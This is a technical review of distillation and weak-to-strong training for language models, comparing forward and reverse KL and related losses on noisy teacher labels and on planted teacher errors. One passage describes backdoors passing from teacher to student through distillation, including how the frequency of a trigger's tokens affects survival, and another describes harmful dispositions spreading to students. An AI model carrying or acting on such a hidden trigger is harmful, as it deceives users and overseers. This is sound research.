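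EleutherAI found much weaker effects when it trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B. It left out four of its 25 datasets on which all the models were almost perfect. The confidence loss beat cross-entropy on 16 of the other 21, but the improvement was not significant in tests that took the size of the differences into account. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues' results would predict only a small effect for models of these sizes.

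Two other losses did no better. One penalised the student's entropy directly. Xu and colleagues' inequality seems to imply that low entropy by itself makes a student more likely to outperform its teacher, and if so, this penalty should have helped. The other loss skipped every example on which the student was already confident, so that the teacher could not overturn those answers. EleutherAI didn't test reverse KL.

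### Reverse KL with real weak labels

Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse divergence on models that predict which of two responses people prefer. They used two datasets, CAI-Harmless for harmlessness and HH-RLHF for helpfulness. Each provided 4,000 examples with true labels, 4,000 for the teacher to label and 4,000 for testing. Four sizes of GPT-2 formed six teacher-student pairs, giving 12 settings across the two datasets. Each student trained for one epoch, and the accuracies are averages over three runs.

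Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. But when Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia, another family of open models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12 settings. If each setting were a fair coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 39% of the time.

Reverse cross-entropy's advantage with GPT-2 may also be small. In similar tests by Xu and colleagues, its accuracy ranged from 0.07 percentage points below that of ordinary cross-entropy to 0.67 points above.

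Yao and colleagues suggest that Pythia teachers put less noise on answers to which they assign low probability, which leaves less for reverse KL to filter out. But that can't change the student's choice between two answers, so a better explanation is that the two losses weight confident labels differently.

A student with a new output layer starts by giving each class a probability near 0.5. By the earlier formulas for a two-way decision, a label of 0.999 then pushes the student 8 times as hard as a label of 0.7 under reverse KL, but only 2.5 times as hard under forward KL. Reverse KL therefore makes better use of the teacher's labels if the confident ones are right more often than the less confident ones.

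Reverse KL could also have won by learning faster, since it pushes an undecided student harder than forward KL does when the teacher is confident. An epoch was only 250 updates, and Yao and colleagues used the same learning rate for every loss. Each loss should have its own, because Piskorz and colleagues found that reverse KL was much more sensitive to the learning rate in ordinary distillation. With a shared rate, the 12 wins don't show whether reverse KL filters out errors or just learns faster in a short run.

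### Inverted labels

If reverse KL helps by resisting a teacher's errors, adding errors should increase its advantage. Yao, Xu and colleagues tested this on the same two datasets with GPT-2 models. They swapped the probabilities of the two answers in 10% to 50% of the teacher's labels, so a label of 0.9 became 0.1.

In the paper's experiments, "KL" must mean forward KL, with the teacher first, because it gives almost exactly the same results as cross-entropy. "Reverse KL" therefore has its usual meaning, although the paper's formulas put the student first, which would swap the two. The order makes no difference for Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon or Jeffreys, which is the sum of the two directions of KL.

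With no inverted labels, reverse KL and Jeffreys were the most likely to beat cross-entropy. With 10% to 40% of labels inverted, cross-entropy got much worse, and reverse KL still beat it in many cases. Hellinger was the most robust, sometimes beating the next best loss by up to 3 percentage points.

Yao, Xu and colleagues attribute Hellinger's success partly to its upper limit, which stops any one label from having too much influence. They created errors by inverting labels, which may also have put reverse KL at a disadvantage. An inverted label is exactly as confident as the original, so inverting a teacher's most confident correct labels turns them into its most confident mistakes. As more labels are inverted, confidence becomes a less reliable sign that a label is right, and reverse KL gains less from relying on confident labels.

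The results at 50% are strange. These are average accuracies over the six pairs:

| Loss | CAI-Harmless | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 29.5 | 52.0 |
| Hellinger | 30.3 | 54.5 |
| Jeffreys | 30.8 | 52.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 33.2 | 51.8 |
| Chi-squared | 35.4 | 52.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 35.4 | 53.0 |

On CAI-Harmless, reverse KL did worse than cross-entropy in five of the six pairs. The largest gap was for GPT-2-Medium taught by GPT-2-Base, with 30.2% for reverse KL and 40.4% for cross-entropy. On HH-RLHF, reverse KL did slightly better than cross-entropy in five of the six pairs.

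Randomly inverting half the labels should leave the student nothing to learn, so its accuracy should be near 50%. An accuracy of 30% means the student learned to tell the two answers apart but usually chose the wrong one. Yao, Xu and colleagues say that such noisy labels can push accuracy below random guessing, but they don't explain why.

A small surplus of wrong labels could be responsible. If 2,010 of the 4,000 labels are wrong and the inputs don't show which, the student fits the labels best by predicting the opposite of the truth every time. The order of the examples could have a similar effect if more of the inverted labels came late in the epoch.

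In either case, a low score on CAI-Harmless, where every loss in the table did worse than chance, would mean that the student had learned the misleading pattern especially well. The 50% results therefore don't establish Yao, Xu and colleagues' conclusion that Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared resist errors better than cross-entropy.

The results for 10% to 40% are more useful. However, random inversion is a mild test because students learn random errors more slowly than the errors of a real weak model, as Burns and colleagues found.

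### Labels with less confidence

Xu and colleagues corrupted the labels differently, by shrinking the teacher's confidence. They multiplied each probability's distance from 0.5 by a factor s. With s at 0.001, a label of 0.9 becomes 0.5004 and a label of 0.1 becomes 0.4996, so each label still favours the same answer, but only very slightly.

As s fell, students trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly lost accuracy, while students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even at s = 0.001. The same thing happened in ordinary distillation, where the teacher was the larger model, and with Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters.

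Reverse KL was not robust in this way, even though it differs from reverse cross-entropy only by an entropy term. The arithmetic shows why that term matters. Suppose a student happens to start at 0.52 on an example whose label has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.4996, and at 0.48 on one whose label has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.5004. These are the pushes on the student's log-odds:

| Loss | Student at 0.52, label 0.4996 | Student at 0.48, label 0.5004 | Student at 0.52, label 0.5004 |
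|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.0204 | +0.0204 | −0.0196 |
| Reverse KL | −0.0204 | +0.0204 | −0.0196 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.0004 | +0.0004 | +0.0004 |

In the last column, the student already leans towards the answer the teacher prefers. Cross-entropy and reverse KL push its probability back towards one half, because its small lead is far larger than the teacher's. In all three cases, these two losses mostly correct the student's random starting point, and the teacher's preference hardly affects the size of the push. Reverse cross-entropy pushes much more weakly, but always towards the answer the teacher prefers.

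Xu and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Reverse cross-entropy produced smaller gradients than cross-entropy, but they pointed in more consistent directions from one batch of examples to the next. The students' weights also moved further from their starting values.

A student that matched the shrunken labels exactly would still give the same answers as the teacher, because 0.5004 is above 0.5. Cross-entropy students fail because they can't learn such tiny differences in so short a run.

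### Uncertainty is not error

Yao, Xu and colleagues describe their losses as robust to noise, and Xu and colleagues describe theirs as robust to uncertainty, but only the experiments with inverted labels test whether a student can reject a weak teacher's mistakes.

If the right answer has a label of 0.9, shrinking the label to 0.5004 leaves the teacher's preference correct, but inverting it to 0.1 makes the preference wrong. A loss that does not depend on the teacher's confidence trains the student on the teacher's preference at full strength, so it works well on the shrunken label but offers no protection against the inverted one.

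Yao, Xu and colleagues did not test reverse cross-entropy on inverted labels, and Xu and colleagues did not test the Hellinger loss on shrunken labels. Neither study therefore shows whether one loss can handle both an underconfident teacher and a wrong one.

### Combining the losses

Xu and colleagues also compared losses on the weak teacher's unaltered labels. Two of the losses combine ordinary and reverse cross-entropy. The switching loss is the one that changes between them at a confidence threshold, and the weighted sum uses both on every label. The table gives the average accuracy over three teacher-student pairs in each row:

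| Dataset and models | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Switching loss | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless, GPT-2 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| CAI-Harmless, Qwen | 96.3 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| HH-RLHF, GPT-2 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.6 |

With Qwen students of 7 or 14 billion parameters, ordinary cross-entropy beat reverse cross-entropy in all three pairs on CAI-Harmless and lost in all three on HH-RLHF. So neither direction is better in general, even with the same models and kind of task.

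A combined loss came first or tied for first in all 12 pairs. But each result for the combined losses and the confidence loss is the best of four to six settings, while the two plain losses had no such settings to tune. Picking the best of several runs raises a score even if the settings make no real difference. This could explain the smallest gains, such as the 0.05 points by which the switching loss beat cross-entropy for one Qwen pair on CAI-Harmless. It is less likely to explain the largest gain, from 66.0% to 69.2% on HH-RLHF.

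Nearly all these experiments use tasks with two possible answers. The exception is an ImageNet test with 1,000 categories, in which a weak classifier taught two stronger ones. The stronger classifiers reached 44.7% and 54.6% accuracy with reverse cross-entropy, compared with 61.7% and 66.7% with ordinary cross-entropy.

A likely reason is that reverse cross-entropy's gradient for an answer, like reverse KL's, is multiplied by the student's probability of that answer. With 1,000 categories, an untrained student gives each a probability of about 0.001. If the teacher gives one category 0.9 and divides the rest equally, the initial gradient on that category's logit is about 100 times smaller under reverse cross-entropy than under ordinary cross-entropy. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so success with two answers is poor evidence of how these losses would behave in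 text generation.

### Changing the labels instead of the loss

A test on medical images suggests that a better loss can limit the harm from weak labels without making them worth using. In *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), students trained on 5,000 weak labels from a vision-language model, together with 10 to 1,000 true labels. With at least 50 true labels, students did better without the weak ones under all five training methods.

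One of those methods was Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy, with a setting equivalent to α = 0.3. Another, Co-teaching, trains two networks together. With 500 or 1,000 true labels, both did substantially better than ordinary cross-entropy on the mixed labels. But with 1,000, Co-teaching scored 0.755 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while training on the true labels alone scored 0.854.

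Some newer methods use a few true labels to decide which weak labels to keep. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate network to predict whether each weak label is reliable, then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be reliable. The student can then become the teacher for the next round. EleutherAI had tried filtering without true labels, by removing the weak labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the student's internal representations. Students trained on the remaining labels did worse than those trained on all of them. The two results are only loosely comparable because the models and tasks differ, but true labels give a filter information about errors that no divergence between teacher and student contains.

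Other methods change what the teacher passes on. *Allspark* (2026) describes several that transfer only what a weak model learned in training, instead of all its predictions. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student is Qwen3-8B, and its training target is

student's original probability × (trained weak model / untrained weak model)^strength,

rescaled to sum to 1. If both weak models give "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.02, their ratios are both 1 and the student's original answer stands.

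An error that the weak model learned in training still affects the target, but less strongly. Suppose training raised the weak model's probability for "Sydney" from 50% to 98%, with the rest on "Canberra", and the student originally gave "Sydney" 0.1%. At a strength of 1, the target gives "Sydney" about 5%, compared with 98% in the weak model's own label.

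## Which teacher errors language model students pick up

Most of the experiments with weak supervisors had a model choose between two answers. A language model writing text makes a choice at every token, and its teacher may be wrong at only a few of them. Reverse KL has only a small gradient on tokens to which the student gives low probability, so the student should be slow to pick up errors that it hardly ever makes. With forward KL, it should pick them up quickly.

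Li and colleagues built ErrOPD to test this prediction. They planted an error in a teacher, trained students with each direction of KL divergence, and counted how often the students made the same error.

### A planted error

The models had to score eight items, such as products from a shopping search, and write the scores as a list in JSON, a common data format. Li and colleagues trained the students on correct lists, and the teachers on data in which about a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item. Before distillation, the teachers ended their lists one item early in 19–22% of samples, while the students did so in at most one of 808 samples.

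Each student then trained on lists it had written, for 42 steps of 128 prompts. The forward and reverse KL runs started from the same student and used the same teacher, prompts and learning rate. With reverse KL, the teacher scored each token the student had written. With forward KL, the teacher produced its own token at every position in the student's text, and the student learned to predict it. Some students had a different teacher, which sometimes repeated an item's ID in the middle of the list.

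| Student and teacher | Planted error | Teacher's error rate (%) | Student's rise with forward KL (points) | Student's rise with reverse KL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion from 4 billion | Early close | 19.4 | 13.4 | Under 0.05 |
| Llama, 3 billion from 8 billion | Early close | 21.8 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion from 9 billion | Early close | 22.0 | 19.7 | Under 0.05 |
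| Qwen3.5, 2 billion from 9 billion | Early close | 22.0 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion from 9 billion | Early close | 22.0 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion from 32 billion | Early close | 20.8 | 23.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion from 4 billion | Repeated ID | 20.1 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Llama, 3 billion from 8 billion | Repeated ID | 18.8 | 14.3 | 0 |

In two tests with SQL, a language for querying databases, students picked up their teacher's error with forward KL but not with reverse KL. One teacher sometimes added a sentence after its query, and the other sometimes wrote a query for two results instead of one. A test on extracting names from text was inconclusive because students rarely picked up the teacher's error with either divergence.

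Forward KL sometimes taught students only part of an error. In the first SQL test, students kept writing after the query in 25% of samples, more often than their teacher, but they never wrote the teacher's sentence. Another teacher sometimes replaced a product's ID with an invented ten-token ID. Its students learned to start a false ID but never completed the teacher's version. They had little chance to learn the rest, because a student trains on the later tokens of an error only after writing the first one itself.

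All these teachers usually made the right choice. Li and colleagues also trained a teacher that closed its lists early in 78% of samples, which is closer to a confident mistake. Forward KL raised the error rate of this teacher's students by 63 points. The students trained with reverse KL never made the error in 800 samples each.

On the tokens that gave the items' scores, the reverse-KL students moved towards their teachers faster than the forward-KL students did. But at the point where the list could end early, the reverse-KL students' divergence from their teachers fell by less than 1%, compared with 72–80% for the forward-KL students.

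### The size of the push

Li and colleagues tested whether reverse KL raised the error rate less only because it changed the students less. They raised the learning rate tenfold, which made reverse KL change the students' weights slightly more per step than forward KL did. After 42 steps, reverse KL had still raised the error rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 22.9 for forward KL. In several of the reverse-KL runs, though, the error appeared during training and then faded.

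The students might also have avoided the error because they never wrote it during training. The Qwen3 student closed its list early about once in 9,000 samples, and it wrote only 5,376 lists during training. Li and colleagues therefore tried a version of reverse KL that compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token, not just the ones the student writes. After 42 steps with this version, the students made the error in only 2 of 4,000 samples.

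The remaining possible explanation was the size of the gradient at the choice after the seventh item. On text written by the untrained Qwen3 student, that choice accounted for about 0.1% of the total reverse-KL gradient but 5–14% of the forward-KL gradient. Li and colleagues kept the direction of the reverse-KL gradient at that choice and increased its size to match forward KL's, leaving the gradients at all other tokens unchanged. Every student then picked up the error. Qwen3 students made it in 20% of samples and Llama students in 24%.

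They also ran the opposite test, shrinking forward KL's gradient at that choice to the size of reverse KL's. Llama students then never made the error in 2,424 samples. Qwen3 students still made it in 8.8% of samples, about half as often as with ordinary forward KL, so what they learned at other tokens must have contributed.

These interventions are better evidence than a comparison of finished students because they change only the gradient at one decision. They also show that the protection is easily lost. Tripling reverse KL's gradient at that decision led Qwen3 students to make the error in 7% of samples, and replacing 5% of the reverse-KL objective with forward KL led them to make it in about 10%. An engineer who adds a little forward KL to preserve the teacher's variety may also cause the student to learn rare errors.

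### When reverse KL passes an error on

Li and colleagues describe the effect as a delay. When they trained Qwen3 students for 210 steps instead of 42, three out of eight came to make the error about as often as the teacher, while the other five almost never made it. With the version of reverse KL that compares every token, all five students picked it up. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 students and one of 24 Llama students ended up making the error about as often as their teacher. Li and colleagues don't know why the model families differ.

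The delay also disappears if the student already makes the error occasionally. Li and colleagues prepared students with different starting error rates and trained each with reverse KL for 42 steps:

| Student | Starting error rate (%) | Rise with reverse KL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.01 | Under 0.05 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.11 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 1.3 | 19.8 |
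| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 0.33 | 14.7 |

A student that makes an error once in 1,000 samples would look almost perfect in most tests, but that rate can be high enough for it to learn the error quickly under reverse KL.

An error can also spread through a related decision that the student makes often. Li and colleagues trained a student that often continued lists past the eighth item but never closed them early. Reverse KL corrected the overlong lists but also raised the rate of early closing by 9 points. Training with a teacher that lacked the planted error corrected the overlong lists just as well and left early closing almost unchanged. The student probably learned to close lists sooner in general, which affected its decision after the seventh item.

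Some training recipes are meant to produce a student better than its teacher by exaggerating the difference between the teacher and the original student, which makes such errors worse. With moderate exaggeration, early closing rose by 95 points in the student that had written overlong lists and by 48 points in the student that began with a 1.3% error rate.

### Habits and traits

Piskorz and colleagues found a similar difference between forward and reverse KL for a teacher behavior that isn't an error. They instructed a 3-billion-parameter teacher to reason only in Spanish and distilled it into a 1.5-billion-parameter student on science questions. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept writing in English. Students trained with forward KL on their own text, or with either direction on the teacher's text, switched almost completely to Spanish.

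Piskorz and colleagues suggest that English remains likely under the teacher after English text, so a reverse-KL student can match the teacher without changing language. The result for teacher-written text also fits the ErrOPD findings. After a Spanish sentence, Spanish words are no longer unlikely under the student, so reverse KL can change their probabilities at full strength. Reverse KL may therefore offer much less protection against teacher errors when the teacher writes the training text.

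Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, report a result that seems to conflict with ErrOPD. They trained teachers to respond harmfully to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice. This also made the teachers' responses to other requests more harmful. The students started as copies of the same models from before this training, and learned from the teachers on harmless prompts.

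Before distillation, a Llama student gave harmful responses to 6.7% of the test prompts, compared with an average of 83.3% for its teachers. Askin and colleagues removed harmful responses from the teachers' text, but ordinary fine-tuning on it still raised the student's rate to 57.6%. Forward KL on the same kind of text raised it to 71.5%. Reverse KL on text the student wrote raised it to 67.2%, which was also more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

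Two explanations make the conflict with ErrOPD smaller than it looks. First, this student already gave harmful responses far more often than the one in 1,000 at which reverse KL began to pass on errors in ErrOPD. Second, a harmful disposition can affect the probabilities of many common words, so it doesn't depend on one rare token. A further test supports the second explanation. When Askin and colleagues removed harmful responses from the student's own training text, reverse KL passed on the trait just as strongly after three rounds of training, so the student can't have acquired it only by repeating its own occasional harmful responses.

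The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, because the forward-KL students trained on text from the teacher, while the reverse-KL students trained on text they generated themselves. Reverse KL's advantage over fine-tuning depended on the prompts. When the prompts were maths problems, about 25% of the student's test responses were harmful after either method.

A backdoor can pass to a student in the same way. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the teacher gives harmful answers when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The student, whose training prompts also contained the trigger, learned to respond harmfully to it while becoming better at refusing harmful requests without it. Limiting how much the teacher's score for a token could affect the student delayed the backdoor's transfer in some tests but did not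 reliably prevent it. According to Li and colleagues, De Muri and colleagues found in 2025 that backdoors survive distillation when their triggers consist of common tokens but not when they consist of rare ones. This fits the idea that traits spread through decisions the student often faces.

### When the teacher misjudges the student's text

Reverse KL most strongly affects tokens that the student writes often, so it doesn't protect the student if the teacher misjudges those tokens. *When Teachers Mislead* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that such misjudgments are common. A teacher may give a low score to a valid step because the wording is unusual, or a high score to a familiar phrase that is irrelevant to the question.

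The method identifies scores that don't depend on the prompt. It compares the student's and teacher's log-probabilities for a token with and without the prompt. If the gap is large with the prompt and hardly changes without it, the method leaves that token out of training.

Jiang and colleagues trained all their students with reverse KL on text the students had generated. Leaving out the suspect tokens raised the average score from 28.5 to 30.4 on maths tests, from 50.5 to 54.0 on image understanding tests and from 60.4 to 63.5 on visual reasoning tests. Removing a similar number of tokens at random gave almost no gain on one visual reasoning test and a small loss on another, so the choice of tokens mattered. However, the researchers measured only the students' final scores and didn't check whether the teacher was wrong about the removed tokens. Their results show that reverse KL lets some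 harmful signals through, but they didn't test forward KL, so the results don't show whether it would let through more.

A teacher can also reinforce a mistake the student made first, because it judges each token by the text before it, as in Thinking Machines Lab's ice-cube example. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, looked for this by training students on maths problems they often got wrong. The main student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its main teacher had 4 billion. They tried both directions of KL and several ways of changing the student, from adjusting all its weights to adding a small trainable component. None of these improved the student's accuracy on AIME 2024, and most reduced it, even as its divergence from the teacher kept falling.

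Yang and colleagues report declines in accuracy in all eight configurations they count, which would happen less than 1% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. But one of the eight had no teacher and another imitated reference solutions, so neither was on-policy distillation. The test has only 30 problems, and in three runs of one configuration the loss in accuracy ranged from zero to 20 points. The study gives reason to doubt that training on failed problems helps, but it can't show how much harm such training does.

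The same training method worked in an easier setting. A smaller student's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 43.6% to 48.2% when Yang and colleagues did not limit its training to problems it had failed. This shows that the software worked, but not that the student's wrong text caused the earlier decline, because the student, the teacher and the difficulty of the problems all changed. If wrong text did cause the decline, changing the direction of KL would not be enough to fix it, because the teacher would still be scoring the same mistaken text.

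### Noisy experts

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, analyse a teacher that knows the right choice but sometimes makes a random mistake. If p* is the distribution of the ideal teacher and n is the noise, the student sees only

p = (1 − η)p* + ηn,

where η is the share of noise. They ask how many examples the student needs in order to do nearly as well as p*.

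Learning from solutions written by the teacher is very inefficient when those solutions are long. If the teacher makes a random mistake on 20% of steps, only about one in 1,000 of its 31-step solutions contains no mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of examples the student needs in this case grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the student instead writes the solutions and the teacher suggests a choice at each step, the number of examples grows no faster than the square of the number of steps.

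Their method also avoids teaching the student the noise by adding the same noise to the student's probabilities before comparing them with the teacher's. Suppose the teacher makes the right choice 80% of the time and one particular wrong choice 20% of the time. Under either direction of KL, an ordinary student would match this teacher by also making the wrong choice 20% of the time. Under the new method, after the noise is added, a student that always makes the right choice matches the teacher exactly.

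This requires knowing the noise, but Sriraman and colleagues also prove a result for unknown noise when the ideal teacher always makes one particular choice at each step. The number of examples needed then grows without limit as the most common mistake gets closer to being as likely as the right choice. The theory therefore covers a teacher that makes occasional mistakes, but not one that is confidently wrong about a fact.

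The guarantees hold for both directions of KL. In experiments with noisy teachers on modular addition and grade-school maths, both the forward and reverse versions of the method did much better than standard on-policy distillation. Removing the noise from the comparison mattered more in these experiments than the choice of direction.

Li and colleagues also cite Tiapkin and colleagues' 2025 paper on "teacher hacking", in which a student matches its teacher more closely by exploiting the teacher's flaws. Tiapkin and colleagues found that generating new training text during distillation limits this. ErrOPD shows that new text isn't enough by itself. All the students in its main comparison wrote new text throughout training, and those that used forward KL still picked up the planted errors.

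### Checking sampled outputs

People often test language models with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, but this can miss errors that a student makes only sometimes. A student that closes its list early 20% of the time when sampled will never do so under greedy decoding, because continuing the list is still more likely. In ErrOPD, 99.7% of the forward-KL Qwen3 students' greedy outputs were valid, even though about 13% of their sampled outputs contained the planted error. Greedy decoding did reveal some damage in the Llama and Olmo 3 students.

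This also helps reconcile ErrOPD with the work on noisy experts. A mistake that remains less likely than the right choice may never appear under greedy decoding, but it will appear regularly if the student samples its answers.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing sampled outputs as well as greedy ones, and measuring before distillation how often the student already makes each of the teacher's known errors. For the second test, an engineer must check about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. A program can check that many outputs for badly formed lists, but checking them for false statements is much harder.

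Evaluations can also miss the problem by scoring only the outputs that a program can read. Li and colleagues compared 13 groups of saved models, each with at least one working model and one whose outputs were mostly invalid. In eight of the groups, the model with the highest score among readable outputs was a failing one. When each invalid output counted as zero, the highest-scoring model was never a failing one.

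### Teachers weaker than their students

Teachers are larger than their students in ErrOPD and in the main experiments of Piskorz, Jiang, Yang and their colleagues. Askin and colleagues used a teacher and student of the same size. These studies therefore show how a student can inherit particular flaws from a teacher that is otherwise at least as capable, which is different from learning from a teacher that is worse at the task.

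If ErrOPD's explanation is right, whether a student picks up an error depends less on the two models' relative size than on how often the student already makes that error. A weak teacher's mistakes are often on hard questions, where even a strong student may give the wrong answer more than once in 1,000 tries. In ErrOPD, students trained with reverse KL quickly picked up errors they already made about that often, so reverse KL may offer little protection on such questions.

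The planted errors also differ from many real ones. ErrOPD's teachers closed lists early at random, whereas a weak teacher may make the same factual mistake every time. The teacher that erred in 78% of samples is the closest to a consistently wrong one, and training with reverse KL still kept the student from picking up its error for 42 steps. A direct test would use a weaker teacher with consistent factual errors and train students on their own text with each direction of KL.

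### Rare good behaviour

If a student almost never takes a useful step that its teacher often takes, the reverse-KL formula implies that the student will learn the step with the same delay as an error. Li and colleagues did not test this with a planted good behaviour and say the question remains open.

The delay may have occurred in a study by Gou and colleagues (2026), who tried to teach students what an AI agent had learned from experience. With forward KL on tokens that the teacher chose, students performed almost as well as a model that had the experience in its prompt. With reverse KL on tokens that the student chose, they performed little better than a model without it. Gou and colleagues suggest that these students rarely tried the actions that the experience would have recommended. But the two groups trained on text from different sources, so the direction of the KL divergence may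 not be the only cause of the gap.

Students also learn other useful abilities easily under reverse KL. In a maths experiment by Li and colleagues, a student's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.5% to about 40% after 30 training steps. The student also adopted many of the teacher's phrases, including some that had not appeared in any of 1,024 samples taken from it before distillation. For phrases like these, the typical student closed 97% of the gap between its original rate of use and the teacher's.

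This does not rule out a delay in learning rare good behaviour. The maths students had about 57 times as much training as those in the main ErrOPD tests, measured by learning rate, prompts and steps. Most of the new phrases were made up of words the student already used, and a phrase missing from 1,024 samples could still be about as common as the errors that students picked up quickly under reverse KL. The students' answers also became about six times longer, which gave each phrase more chances to appear.

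Askin and colleagues found that reverse KL can also restore good behaviour. When they trained harmful students with a harmless teacher, the rate of harmful responses fell almost to its original level. Those students probably still gave some harmless responses before this training, so the good behaviour may not have been rare enough to delay learning.

In one of the ErrOPD tests, reverse KL taught a student a useful skill without teaching it a rare error. Li and colleagues started with a student that was worse at ranking products and trained it for 210 steps. Reverse KL raised its ranking score from 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect, and the student never made the planted error, closing a list early, in 12,000 samples. Forward KL also improved the ranking, but from step 84 onwards its students closed their lists early in 18–21% of samples. The student had to choose scores in every list, so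 reverse KL could improve those choices quickly, but it almost never closed a list early, so reverse KL had little opportunity to reinforce that error.

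## What happens to the student's own uncertainty

Even a student that avoids its teacher's errors will make some of its own, so people who use it need to know which answers to check. The student's probabilities help with this only if they are lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Forward KL tends to make a student less certain than its teacher, and reverse KL tends to make it more certain. Zucchet and Linderman work out when each effect occurs and, for forward KL, its exact size.

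### Why forward KL adds uncertainty

At an optimum of forward KL, averaged over all the contexts the student trains on,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(p‖q).

The student is less certain than its teacher by exactly the divergence that remains after training. This holds at any local optimum for a model with a softmax output layer, even if the fit is poor.

The proof multiplies all the student's logits, z, by 1 + ε, for a small positive ε. This makes the student slightly more certain in every context and changes the forward KL at a rate of Σ (q − p)z, averaged over contexts. At an optimum this rate must be zero, because otherwise scaling the logits up or down would reduce the loss. In each context, log q is z minus a constant, and p and q both sum to 1, so replacing z with log q doesn't change the rate. The student's entropy, −Σ q log q, therefore has the same average as its cross-entropy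 with the teacher, −Σ p log q, which equals H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The earlier student with a single weight provides a check. Its teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on questions of kind A and 0.50 on kind B. The entropies are:

| | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.199 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| Forward KL | 0.689 | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Reverse KL, best solution | 0.212 | 0.002 | 0.107 |
| Reverse KL, local minimum | 0.676 | 0.559 | 0.618 |

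Training with forward KL raises the student's average uncertainty by 0.227, which equals the forward KL that remains between student and teacher. This equality holds only for the average. On B, where the teacher is undecided, the student is slightly more certain than the teacher.

Reverse KL can make the student's entropy lower or higher than the teacher's. The best solution has much lower entropy, but training may stop at a local minimum where the entropy is higher.

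### When reverse KL removes uncertainty

Zucchet and Linderman's scaling argument does not determine the student's entropy under reverse KL, so they studied that entropy mainly with their toy model, in which one weight matrix serves many contexts. Reverse KL usually lowered the student's entropy below the teacher's. When they gave the student too many contexts to fit, or a teacher that spread its probability too widely, the student's entropy jumped above the teacher's.

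This may follow from the formula for reverse KL, which is reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy. If the teacher gives all the answers almost equal probability, the reverse cross-entropy hardly depends on which ones the student makes most likely, and the entropy term dominates.

Zucchet and Linderman prove that when the teacher is nearly uniform, forward and reverse divergence produce about the same student. A student with h features that must learn n unrelated contexts loses a fraction 1 − h/n of the teacher's distance from maximum entropy. With their default of 128 features and 2,048 contexts, the student loses 94% of that distance, so it is close to guessing.

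They also tried the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose weight β runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Early in training, entropy fell smoothly as β rose. At convergence, it dropped abruptly at a certain β, so a β chosen in short runs may behave quite differently in a long one.

Truncation also affects entropy. Implementations that compare only the k most likely tokens either rescale those tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 or group all the other tokens into one extra option. Suppose the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the comparison keeps the teacher's top two. With rescaling, a student that gives them 0.300, 0.195 and 0.505 has zero loss, because its ratio of A to B matches the teacher's. With an extra option for C, the loss would be above zero.

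In the toy model, when the student chose the tokens, rescaling kept entropy about the same for every k, at least early in training, while the extra option raised entropy as k fell. This early pattern reversed when the teacher chose the tokens.

### Entropy in real language models

Ordinary training on text minimizes forward KL with the text as the teacher. If training has converged, a model's average entropy should therefore equal its cross-entropy loss on that text. Zucchet and Linderman found that the two matched closely in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. Fine-tuning the OLMo 2 models on new data broke the match on the old data, as the theory allows. Larger models had lower losses and so lower entropy.

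In on-policy distillation, either reverse KL or training on student-written text could reduce the student's entropy. To separate these effects, Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on maths problems, using forward and reverse KL on both the student's own text and its teacher's. They did this with each of three teachers, for a total of 12 runs.

Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's. Training on its own text gave slightly higher entropy, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as that of KL direction. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from applying reverse KL to each token, and training on the student's own text slightly offsets it.

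The extra entropy also affected accuracy. When the students sampled from their full probabilities, reverse KL slightly improved accuracy and forward KL reduced it. At a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, all 12 students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, compared with 42.9% before training. The forward-KL students had probably learned something useful but were sampling too many unlikely tokens.

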